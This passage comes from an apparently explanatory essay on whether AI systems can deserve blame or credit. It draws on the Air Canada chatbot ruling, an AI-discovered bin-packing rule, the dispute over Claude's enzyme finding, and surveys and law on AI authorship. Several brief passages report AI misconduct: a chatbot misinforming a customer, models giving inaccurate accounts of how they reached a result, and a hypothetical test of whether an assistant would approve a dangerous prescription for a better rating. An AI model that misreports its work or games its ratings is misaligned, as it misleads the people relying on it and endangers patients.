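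Matthias's argument depends on exactly what people can't predict. The clinic's managers could easily have known that the assistant would miss some combinations, even though they couldn't have known it would miss that one on that Tuesday. If they cut human checks to save money, they may deserve blame for negligence. Similarly, a man who lets an aggressive dog run loose may deserve blame even though he can't predict whom it will bite. Matthias's argument is stronger where everyone tested the system thoroughly and kept sensible checks. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but that is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI.

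Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him to explain what happened and how he tried to prevent it. Kiener concludes that someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

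If a self-driving lorry kills someone, this principle may apply to its software engineers, its testers, the officials who checked that it met safety standards, the designers of its warnings, and the people using it. In the clinic, it could apply to the developers, the managers and the doctor who signed. Kiener thinks the practical difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi makes a related proposal that when many individually neutral actions lead to harm, every agent that contributed is responsible by default, whatever it intended.

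Kiener's view and Matthias's could both be right, because Kiener is discussing who owes an answer, not who deserves blame. If an unlucky accident happens at a careful clinic, many people could have a duty to answer the patient's questions even if none of them should feel guilty.

Blaming the assistant could hide human fault, even if it seems to fill the gap in blame. If a report on Tuesday's accident concluded that "the AI made an error", readers might never ask who had decided that one signature was enough. Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger may be a decisive reason not to blame the system, but they reply that sometimes no human is at fault. They also think people may need to respond to a machine on the spot, for instance to show solidarity with a victim when the real culprit isn't available. But a nurse could comfort Tuesday's patient by saying "this should never have happened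 to you" without blaming the assistant.

Matthias later pointed to companies too, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Liability without a theory of mind

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree about thinking, and they usually don't need that agreement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and it refused to pay.

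In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal didn't have to establish whether the chatbot, which had misinformed Moffatt about bereavement fares, understood what bereavement is. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

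The admissions in October 2026 about an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, likewise came from the company. A company can say what its agent did without taking a position on whether the agent thinks. But admitting what happened doesn't mean accepting legal liability, and neither settles who deserves moral blame.

Liability mainly determines who has to pay or put things right. The law sometimes imposes it without any fault, as when a manufacturer has to pay for an injury from a defective product even though it took every precaution. Someone can also deserve blame for cruelty that breaks no law. Legislators could make AI systems themselves liable without deciding whether they have minds. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility that are meant to avoid the mind-body problem. An insurance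 fund could then pay Tuesday's patient in the assistant's name, much as a company pays from its own assets.

The Air Canada case doesn't show that chatbots can't deserve blame. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees can think. If a human agent had carelessly given Moffatt the same wrong answer over the phone, the airline would probably still have had to pay, and the agent might also have deserved some blame.

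## Whether credit requires understanding

Everyone at the clinic can be glad about Monday's patient without deciding who deserves credit, just as a court can order compensation for a harm without deciding who deserves blame. The assistant might deserve moral praise for its warning, or it might deserve recognition for an achievement. Understanding could be necessary for one kind of credit but not the other.

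### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Kant thinks that if the shopkeeper does this only because honesty is good for business, he does what duty requires, but his act has no moral worth because duty isn't his motive. Even when people help others because they enjoy making them happy, Kant says, their help deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem.

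The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defends a less demanding account in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her view, people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and they deserve more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons. She discusses Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, because he has grown up thinking of Jim as someone's property. But during their journey he has come to see Jim as a person, and Arpaly argues that this is why Huck can't turn him in. Jim's personhood also makes it right to help him, so Huck deserves praise despite his false belief.

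If Arpaly is right, moral praise doesn't require moral understanding as Alison Hills defines it. Huck couldn't explain why he ought to help Jim, and wouldn't even agree that he ought to. Hills thinks understanding matters for moral worth, because someone who merely follows advice isn't acting on the reasons that make the act right. She would give little credit to the trainee who keeps diagnoses private only because a senior nurse told him to. Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016). She requires a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right. The trainee can have both, since he can know the act is right because the nurse told him. Huck has no such knowledge, so by her standard his act lacks moral worth.

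### What praise would demand of a machine

Arpaly's account is the least demanding for a machine, because it doesn't require a belief that the act is right. But the assistant must still have flagged the prescription because of the danger to the patient. If it reacted to an unusual brand name instead, it deserves no praise, even if its explanation mentions bleeding.

Reacting to the right fact isn't enough for credit either, since software that checks prescriptions against a table of dangerous drug pairs does that but has no concern for the patient. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) describes moral concern as an intrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake. Semler thinks a robot without feelings could have such a desire, while Véliz thinks only a sentient being can value anything.

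The assistant needn't be like Kant's shopkeeper just because developers rewarded it in training for safe answers. The reward explains how it came to behave as it does, but it may now aim at something else. Some children whose parents praise them for telling the truth grow up to tell it even when nobody would discover a lie. The shopkeeper would cheat a child if it were good for business. Researchers can test whether the assistant is like him by giving it cases in which approving a dangerous prescription would earn it a better rating. If it still issues the warning, it doesn't have the shopkeeper's motive, though it may not have any concern for the patient either.

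Monday's warning would be weak evidence of concern even if a person had given it. Pharmacists point out dangerous drug combinations as a routine part of their job, and doing so requires no sacrifice. People usually save moral praise for someone who does more than the job requires, or who does it when it is difficult.

### Discovery and competence

Credit for an achievement doesn't depend on moral motives, so a machine might qualify for it more easily than for moral credit. The philosophical debate about this kind of credit has mostly been about scientific discovery.

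Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini proposes two conditions for scientific discovery in *Can AI make scientific discoveries?* (2025). The first, the competence principle, is that the finding must be linked to, or express, the finder's competence in the field. The finder might show this competence by reasoning her way to the result, or by explaining afterwards why it matters. The second, the meta-reflection principle, is that the finder must have some insight into her own competence, such as knowing which of her methods she can trust.

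These principles distinguish discoveries from lucky finds. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck pieces of clay figures. Archaeologists recognized them as part of the Terracotta Army, buried near the tomb of China's first emperor. Few people would say the farmers made a scientific discovery. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik* in 2004 clearly made one. They were looking for an animal between fish and four-legged land animals, used what they knew to predict where its fossils might be, and searched the Canadian Arctic for years.

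Bergamaschi Ganapini concludes that AI systems don't make discoveries, partly because it is usually hard to tell whether a system has picked out the features that matter or others that happened to accompany them in its data. She also doubts that the probabilities a system attaches to its answers amount to insight into its own competence. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* (2025), reply that the first point supports only suspending judgment, because being unable to tell whether a system is competent doesn't show that it is incompetent. Researchers have also begun to look inside some models, so the answer may differ between systems.

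### The student who found the pulsar

Duede and Friedman mainly object that the principles are wrong about people. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the paper charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed bursts recurring at a fixed interval from one patch of sky. She called the signal "scruff" and couldn't say what it was or whether it fitted any theory, but she gathered more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. He and others worked out that the signal came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. The Nobel Prize went to Hewish and not to her, and the controversy over this makes sense only if she was a discoverer. Duede and Friedman conclude that she made a discovery without the competence that Bergamaschi Ganapini requires, and perhaps without any insight into herself except that she didn't know what to think.

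Bell Burnell's case refutes the claim that a discoverer must already be able to explain the importance of what she has found, but it doesn't quite show that credit requires no understanding. She had helped to build the telescope and had spent a long time reading its charts, so she could recognize a trace that looked like neither an ordinary radio source nor interference. This is a kind of competence, though not expertise in astrophysical theory. She also realized that she didn't know what to think of the trace, a reflective insight that many experts fail to have.

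Machines can also find something before anyone understands it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs from Krenn's research that designed quantum physics experiments no human physicist had been able to find. Laboratories have carried out many of them. But people usually needed weeks to understand how a design worked, so Krenn's group wrote another program, Theseus. It represents its solutions as simple graphs that people can normally understand at once. Krenn and Champion use the philosopher Henk de Regt's idea of understanding, which is that a scientist who understands something can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation. By this standard, the older programs gave no sign of understanding their own designs. Duede and Friedman and their opponents disagree about whether the programs nevertheless discovered them.

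### A new rule for packing bins

Duede and Friedman's best example of discovery by a machine comes from a mathematical problem called bin packing. The task is to fit items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, the packer must place each item before seeing the next. Nobody can work out the best arrangement in advance, so people use rules of thumb. The first-fit rule puts an item into the first bin with enough room. The best-fit rule puts it into the bin where it will leave the least space.

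Suppose each bin holds 100 units, and the two open bins have 60 and 40 units left. When an item of size 40 arrives, first-fit puts it into the first bin, while best-fit puts it into the second and fills it exactly.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked for a better rule. According to Duede and Friedman, their system worked like this:

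1. The researchers supplied a packing program with one part missing, a function that scores each bin for the next item.
2. A language model trained on computer code wrote the missing function.
3. The completed program packed a standard sequence of items.
4. An evaluator checked that no bin was over capacity and gave the program a score equal to minus the number of bins it used.
5. A database stored the valid programs with high scores, and the system threw away programs that didn't work.
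6. The model received some of the best programs so far, with a request to improve on them, and the cycle started again.

After about a million cycles, the system had produced a rule that nobody had considered before. The rule first gives every bin with enough room a score *S*. It then finds the bin that best-fit would choose and changes that bin's score to

*S*\* = *S* × *s* − (*r* − *s*)^4

where *s* is the size of the item and *r* is the space left in the bin before the item goes in. The item goes into whichever bin now has the highest score.

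The last term penalizes the gap that the item would leave, and the penalty grows very fast as the gap gets larger. In the example, an item of size 40 would leave no gap in the second bin, so the penalty is zero. An item of size 33 would leave a gap of 7, and the penalty is 7^4, or 2,401. The rule may then put the item into the first bin, where it leaves 27 units that a later item can use. The rule therefore tends to use the tightest bin only when the fit is nearly perfect, and it avoids small gaps that no later item will fill.

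Duede and Friedman credit this discovery to the AI system, although the language model had no special training in mathematics and nothing in the system reflected on its own competence. They add that if credit requires such abilities, it is hard to say who made the discovery, and the rule seems to have come from nowhere.

But the researchers who built a system to find such a rule are obvious candidates for credit. Duede and Friedman answer that the researchers couldn't have found the rule alone. That is true, but Bell Burnell couldn't have found the pulsar without a telescope, and the language model couldn't have found the rule without the evaluator. So being indispensable doesn't make something a discoverer. Duede and Friedman also credit the whole system in some places and the language model in others. The difference matters because the model only proposed rules, and the rest of the system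 selected which ones to keep.

### Gaps in knowledge

Instead of requiring cognitive abilities, Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is one whose work succeeds in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because nothing in astronomy had led anyone to expect her signal. The people who found *Tiktaalik* and the system that found the packing rule bridged gaps that researchers already knew about. The farmers did neither, since they exposed the clay figures by accident while doing something else.

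Much depends on what "succeeds" means. The farmers' digging led to the revelation of a gap, so they would be discoverers if that were enough. Duede and Friedman exclude them, arguing that an accident isn't a success. They say the same about Bergamaschi Ganapini's example of a Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace. The natural explanation is that the child's fall didn't come from any ability. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares knowledge to an archer's shot that hits the target because of her skill rather than because a lucky gust of wind blew the arrow back on course. If success in discovery works like this, it requires competence after all.

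But it requires a much less demanding kind of competence than Bergamaschi Ganapini does. An archer can be skilful without being able to explain how an arrow flies. The packing system found the new rule because it could reliably turn mediocre rules into better ones. A program that printed random rules and happened to print the same one would only have been lucky. Duede and Friedman could accept such a requirement and still be right that a discoverer doesn't need to understand the field.

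But things that don't think can also have an ability this minimal. Natural selection also improves on mediocre designs, and it produced CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, long before any biologist noticed it, yet nobody credits natural selection with the discovery. Duede and Friedman could reply that it filled no gap in anyone's knowledge. The packing system did fill one, but the knowledge was the mathematicians', and the system had no use for it afterwards.

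Their account also has trouble explaining why calculators aren't discoverers. They say that a calculator only speeds up finding answers that people could in principle get without it. But people could in principle write and test a million packing rules by hand. If "in principle" allows unlimited time, the packing system isn't a discoverer either, but if it covers only what people could realistically do, a computer that finishes an enormous multiplication is also a discoverer.

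Duede and Friedman also appeal to how people talk. They imagine that a future version of AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, and an automated process uses that shape to make a cure for hair loss without any human help. They think it would be absurd to call the protein's shape undiscovered. That seems right, but people can agree that a discovery took place and still disagree about whether AlphaFold made it.

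### Discoveries, prizes and groups

Duede and Friedman don't claim that an AI system is a scientist or should win prizes. Saying who made a discovery is partly saying where an idea came from, whereas awarding a prize means evaluating the recipient positively. DeepMind's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, for example, went to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who led the work on AlphaFold, and not to the program. "Credit" in the linking premise means this kind of positive evaluation, so even if Duede and Friedman are right about the packing rule, a sceptic can still deny that the system deserves credit for it.

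However, Duede and Friedman also say that scientists who make discoveries deserve credit and praise because they have revealed or bridged a gap. If that were the whole reason, an AI system that did the same would deserve the same praise. To separate making a discovery from deserving a prize, they need something that a person adds. They consider one candidate, which they call standing. A discoverer might need to be someone other scientists trust, or someone who gives and asks for reasons as a member of the scientific community. They grant that most present AI systems lack standing, but they doubt that discovery requires it. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that hand-washing reduced deaths in a maternity ward, and this was a discovery even though other doctors rejected and shunned him. This is a good argument that discovery doesn't require standing, but it doesn't show that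 an AI system could deserve a prize.

Duede and Friedman suggest a practical reason to keep demanding explanations from scientists. A scientist who can explain why her finding matters helps others decide where to spend money and effort. If laboratories rely on machines that can't do this, they will need another way to sort important results from trivial ones. This would justify giving prizes to people who understand their work, even if understanding isn't part of discovery.

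Other philosophers hold that the discoverer is always a group. For the packing rule, the group might consist of the researchers who chose the problem, the programmers who wrote the evaluator, and the language model. This view fits most modern science better than the story of a lone genius. It also allows for unequal shares of credit, depending on how hard each contribution would have been to replace and how much supervision it needed.

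But a laboratory freezer can be hard to replace too, and it needs very little supervision. Anyone who wants to give the language model a share of the credit and the freezer none has to point to another difference between them. That difference might be understanding, for example, or the ability to produce new solutions. So the group view makes it easier to describe who did what, but it doesn't help settle the dispute about the linking premise.

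### The enzyme dispute

A dispute over this kind of credit began on September 23, 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. It said its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The repeats are stretches of DNA that resemble those in CRISPR, which biologists have made into a gene-editing tool.

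*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent noticed an unusual pattern in the raw DNA near one of the enzymes and recognized that it looked like the repeats in CRISPR. It counted the repeats, measured the spaces between them, and searched the scientific literature for earlier reports. Anthropic's biologists then found experimentally that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but its arrangement with the repeats and a neighbouring gene seemed to be new.

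Claude has a fairly good claim to credit under the competence principle, and a better one than the packing system. Claude compared the pattern with CRISPR and checked whether anyone had reported it, as a competent biologist would. A sceptic could ask whether its report accurately described how it found the pattern, since models' explanations of how they reached a result are sometimes wrong. Claude's claim under the meta-reflection principle is weaker, because it may only have been following instructions when it sent its result to people for review.

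The work has not been peer reviewed, and nobody yet knows what the new system does. So if discovering something required understanding it, Anthropic's biologists wouldn't have discovered the system either.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then objected. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago by analysing the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Claude supposedly found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of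 a paper about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his group's work. He says information about the work may have reached the model in training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

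If the model had learned of his results in training, it would have been recalling them, much as the clinic's assistant might pass an exam by recalling a textbook table. The credit would belong to the Copenhagen group. If people guided the search closely, more of the credit would belong to Anthropic's biologists. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work for one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more impressed by Claude's part. He says it had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data, which is very different from analysing a dataset it was given.

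A third possibility is that Claude and the Copenhagen group found the same thing independently. Mestre's group would then have been first, but Claude might still have made a discovery, because everyone who hadn't seen the group's unpublished work still had the gap in their knowledge. Duede and Friedman don't settle whose knowledge must have the gap.

Anthropic's records of the training data and the instructions could settle much of this. They could show whether Claude had seen Mestre's drafts and how much help it got, without anyone having to decide whether it understands biology. But if the records showed that Claude had worked alone and had never seen the drafts, Duede and Friedman would call it a discoverer, while Bergamaschi Ganapini would still ask whether it had any insight into its own competence.

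### People who use AI

Most people who want credit for work done with AI want it for themselves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that using AI makes it harder for them to earn credit but no harder to deserve blame, which they call a credit-blame asymmetry. They worry that it will lead to "achievement gaps", in which work turns out well but isn't an achievement for anyone who took part. Monday's rescue could be an example, if the assistant can't deserve credit for it either.

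Users can still earn credit. A doctor who had spent months testing the assistant on difficult cases, or who checked each warning against what she knew about the patient, would have contributed her own effort and skill.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They analysed answers from 1,802 people (448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore). Each person read one version of a story about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses a personalized model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contains either information that helps many people or disinformation that harms them. People then rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

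The table shows the average differences in points. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant.

| Country | Credit lost by using a standard model instead of no AI | Credit gained by using a personalized model instead of a standard one | Blame added by using a standard model instead of no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5* | 14.3* | 11.4* |
| United States | 24.7* | 17.6* | 5.5 |
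| China | 11.8* | 5.1 | −3.1 |
| Singapore | no data | 17.6* | no data |

The figures are missing because a programming error showed information about language models to the group without AI, so Earp and colleagues left that group out.

In all three countries with data, people gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model, but not significantly less blame, as the asymmetry predicts. In the United Kingdom, they blamed Robin more when Robin used AI. People everywhere also gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This is weaker evidence, because they did so even when Robin used no AI, and it isn't clear that 60 points of blame can be compared with 60 points of credit.

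The results for the personalized model matter most for the linking premise. Robin does no more work on the post with a personalized model than with a standard one, and skims it just as quickly. Yet in every country with data, Robin got about as much credit with the personalized model as for writing the post by hand, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps people were rewarding the effort Robin had put into the earlier writing, or thought the post contained more of Robin's own ideas. Either way, they seem to have given credit for thinking that Robin did long before the post. For blame, the kind of model made no significant difference except in China, where Robin got about five points more blame for using the personalized one. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for people's experience with AI and attitudes to it.

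Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so their experiment doesn't show whether people gave the credit Robin lost to the language model, to the company that built it, or to nobody.

### Inventors and authors

Patent offices and journals have to decide who gets credit even though philosophers disagree about who deserves it. In the United States, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, and courts define conception as forming, in one's mind, a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This definition seems to require thinking, but the Supreme Court held in *Diamond Rubber v. Consolidated Rubber Tire* (1911) that inventors don't need to understand the scientific principles behind their inventions. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a federal appeals court held that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived of treating HIV with the drug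 AZT before anyone had shown that it would work.

The same appeals court considered AI in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor of two inventions. The judges ruled against him because patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which they took to mean a human being. Thaler would have lost even if DABUS had every thought that an inventor has. The judges said they didn't need to consider the nature of invention, and they declined to decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, although inventors normally have to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor.

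In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that a person who used AI to make an invention could be its inventor only if they had contributed significantly, judged by a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. In November 2025 the office replaced this with guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. If biologists want to patent a gene-editing tool based on the enzymes that Claude found, at least one of them must have conceived the tool, because Claude can't be named as the inventor.

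Journals decide who can be an author by accountability rather than understanding. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare language models with the four criteria for authorship of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They think a model can arguably meet two, by contributing to the research and drafting the paper. It might "approve" the final version in some sense, but not by taking responsibility for it. And it can't be accountable for the work, which is why *Nature* and *Science* refused in 2023 to accept language models as authors. The committee told journals that year not to list chatbots as authors, for a similar reason. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend thanking a model in the acknowledgements if it contributed substantially.

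This view has changed little as AI systems have become more autonomous. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sorts AI contributions into four levels: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. It recommends against listing AI systems as authors at any level and proposes a standard form for disclosing what they did.

Requiring authors to be accountable makes sense because readers need someone to answer for mistakes. But under this rule, a system that can't take blame can't receive credit either, however good its work is. Journals also apply the rule unevenly, since they commonly list scientists who died before publication and can't answer questions about their data. An editor could reply that those scientists took responsibility for their part of the work while they were alive.

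## How the choice of definition changes the verdict

Patent offices and journals can decide who gets credit without asking whether a machine thinks, but anyone who argues from thinking to credit or blame has to ask, and the answer depends on what "thinks" means. The table shows how the argument applies to the clinic's assistant under each of the five definitions of thinking, and under the definition of understanding as a set of abilities. The sceptic needs thinking to be necessary for blame and the enthusiast needs it to be sufficient, so each claim has its own column. "Sufficient" here means enough to make something the sort of agent that can deserve blame.

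| "Thinks" or "understands" means | Necessary for blame? | Sufficient for blame? | Does the assistant qualify? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a thinker | No | No | Probably | Nothing |
| Having inner states with the right causes and effects | Plausibly | No | Partly | Nothing, unless it turns out to lack them |
| Being predictable from beliefs and aims | Plausibly | No | Mostly | Nothing |
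| Having thoughts with a meaning of their own | Plausibly | No | Disputed | It can't deserve blame if it has no such thoughts |
| Having experiences | Disputed | No | Probably not | It can't deserve blame if blame requires experience |
| Having the abilities that make up understanding | Plausibly, if they include moral abilities | Perhaps, if they include moral abilities | It has some of them | It depends which abilities are on the list |

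Most of the entries in the sufficiency column are based on the example of the two-year-old who emptied the pills into the sink. He has experiences, and his thoughts are about the pills without anyone having to interpret them. His beliefs and wants cause his behaviour and help his parents predict it. Nobody thinks he deserves blame, so none of these features is sufficient for blame. Block's lookup table shows that behaviour isn't sufficient either.

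Behaving like a thinker isn't necessary for blame either. Whenever an interrogator in the Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human, a real person failed the test, and that person could still deserve blame. Blame more plausibly requires beliefs and aims that influence what an agent does, because an agent without them would be like the nurse whose arm jerked during a seizure.

The verdict on understanding depends on which abilities the definition requires. Lin says that current models can generalize systematically and reason in several steps within limited domains, but that they have no body, don't keep learning from what happens to them, and lack the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that if understanding means processing information with structures that work like the ones critical to understanding in the human brain,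 then language models have key elements of it. Stating the condition makes clear what readers would be agreeing to. But applying this definition requires knowing which structures are critical in people, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Some cells in the table would change if it were about credit for an achievement. Few people who credit a system with a new rule for packing bins think it felt anything. Abilities also come closer to being enough for credit, since an achievement is largely a success that comes from competence. So the same definition could support recognition for Monday's warning but not moral praise.

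### Thin and rich definitions

One definition is richer than another if everything that meets it also meets the other, but not the other way round. "Weighing moral reasons", for example, is richer than "weighing reasons". A rich definition helps the enthusiast defend the linking premise, because toddlers, bears and lookup tables no longer count as thinkers and can't serve as counterexamples. But it is hard to show that the assistant meets a rich definition. Cappelen and Dever think the one thing everyone in the debate will accept is that there is no consensus about how to find out what a language model's cognitive life is like. It is easy to show that the assistant meets a thin definition, such as producing a reasoning trace, but the linking premise then becomes doubtful.

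The sceptic faces the same trade-off in reverse. Nearly everyone would accept that blame requires thinking in a thin sense, such as having at least some information about what one is doing, but the assistant does think in that sense. It may well lack experience, or thoughts with a meaning of their own, but then the sceptic has to show that blame requires either of these.

A more demanding definition makes the enthusiast's linking premise more plausible only if the added requirement is relevant to blame, as a grasp of moral reasons is. Requiring experiences doesn't help, even though nobody knows how to verify that a machine has them, because a bear that steals food has experiences and doesn't deserve blame.

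### Changing the meaning halfway

Some invented numbers show how much a change of meaning can add to an argument. Suppose that thinking in the rich sense means weighing what an act will do to other people, and why that matters, as a responsible adult does. In the thin sense, it means working through intermediate steps to an answer. An enthusiast might assign these probabilities:

| Meaning of "thinking" | Thinking is sufficient | The assistant thinks | Both |
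|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Thin | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Rich in one premise, thin in the other | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 (illegitimate) |

If the premises are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that both are true. The argument gives the conclusion little support if the term keeps one meaning throughout. It looks strong if we take the higher figure from each row, but that equivocates, because the term then means different things in the two premises.

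Each product is only the support this argument provides. The assistant might be able to deserve blame for some other reason, so 0.09 isn't the probability that it can. Relying on both legitimate arguments together wouldn't bring the enthusiast near 0.855 either, because the probability that at least one of them has two true premises is at most 0.09 + 0.19, or 0.28.

A sceptic can make the same mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sceptic is 0.95 confident that blame requires thinking in the thin sense, but 0.05 confident that the assistant doesn't think in that sense. The product is about 0.05. For the rich sense, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, which give 0.36. The mistake is to multiply the 0.95 from the thin sense by the 0.9 from the rich sense, which gives 0.855 again.

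LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that AI companies and researchers often benefit from this kind of switch. They use "glosslighting" to mean choosing a familiar word that suggests something human, then falling back on a narrow technical meaning when someone objects. One of their examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularized chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The paper left open whether the model was "actually reasoning", but its title said the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that everyone who talks like this means to deceive. An engineer can use "thinking" in good faith to name the intermediate text, and a patient's family who see the label may still conclude the machine weighed the risks.

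In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton finds a similar slide in the argument that language models don't use language because they lack the communicative intentions it requires. In the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, a speaker with a communicative intention wants the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognizes that the speaker wants this. Models plausibly lack intentions this complicated, but people easily go on to conclude that models have no goals at all, or that their sentences aren't about anything. Such intentions are also a doubtful requirement for using language, since a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie probably lacks them.

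### Is reasons-responsiveness a way out?

A middle definition might equate thinking with reasons-responsiveness, which means recognising reasons and acting differently when the reasons differ. This ability has more to do with blame than conversation does and is easier to test for than experience. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a responsible agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, but need only be capable of acting on some of them. They can therefore blame a weak-willed doctor who knows she should check the record and doesn't, while exempting a toddler who sees no moral reasons. They also require an agent to have taken responsibility for the way it makes decisions.

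*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) sets a lower standard, which requires only that a system adjust its behaviour when it gets new information or reasons, and suggests that language models can meet it. A program that looks up each new drug in a table can also meet this standard, so the standard is weak.

A stricter test also checks whether a system ignores things that aren't reasons. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant things, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, would follow the moral rule fell by over 30% on average after unpleasant text. But this model also did worse after neutral or pleasant text, so the mood of the text can't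 explain the whole drop. The larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect in many comparisons.

People may have the same weakness. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics question some of this research, but if the effects are real, a definition that required complete indifference to irrelevant things would exclude people. Reasons-responsiveness has to be a matter of degree, and someone must decide how much is enough for blame.

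It can also be hard to tell which reason a system is responding to. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on healthcare decisions about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The models and the people nearly agreed about how responsible the patients were for their behaviour, and the models were more forgiving towards patients who had stopped. But the models refused to act on these judgments. They may have recognised a reason and failed to respond to it, or they may have responded to a different reason, like a doctor who holds a smoker responsible for smoking but still won't give him worse care.

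The hardest word in the definition is "recognise". *Asymmetric Communication* reports that sceptics distinguish acting for reasons from acting in accordance with them. Keshet says even a model that compares several answers selects one by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as a reason. Leighton likewise separates norm-sensitivity, which is adjusting to norms, from norm-responsibility, which is seeing oneself as bound by them. He thinks models have only the first, partly because a model that accepts a correction may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. But the repeated mistake may reflect a lack of memory, since someone with severe amnesia can sincerely accept a correction and forget it by the next day.

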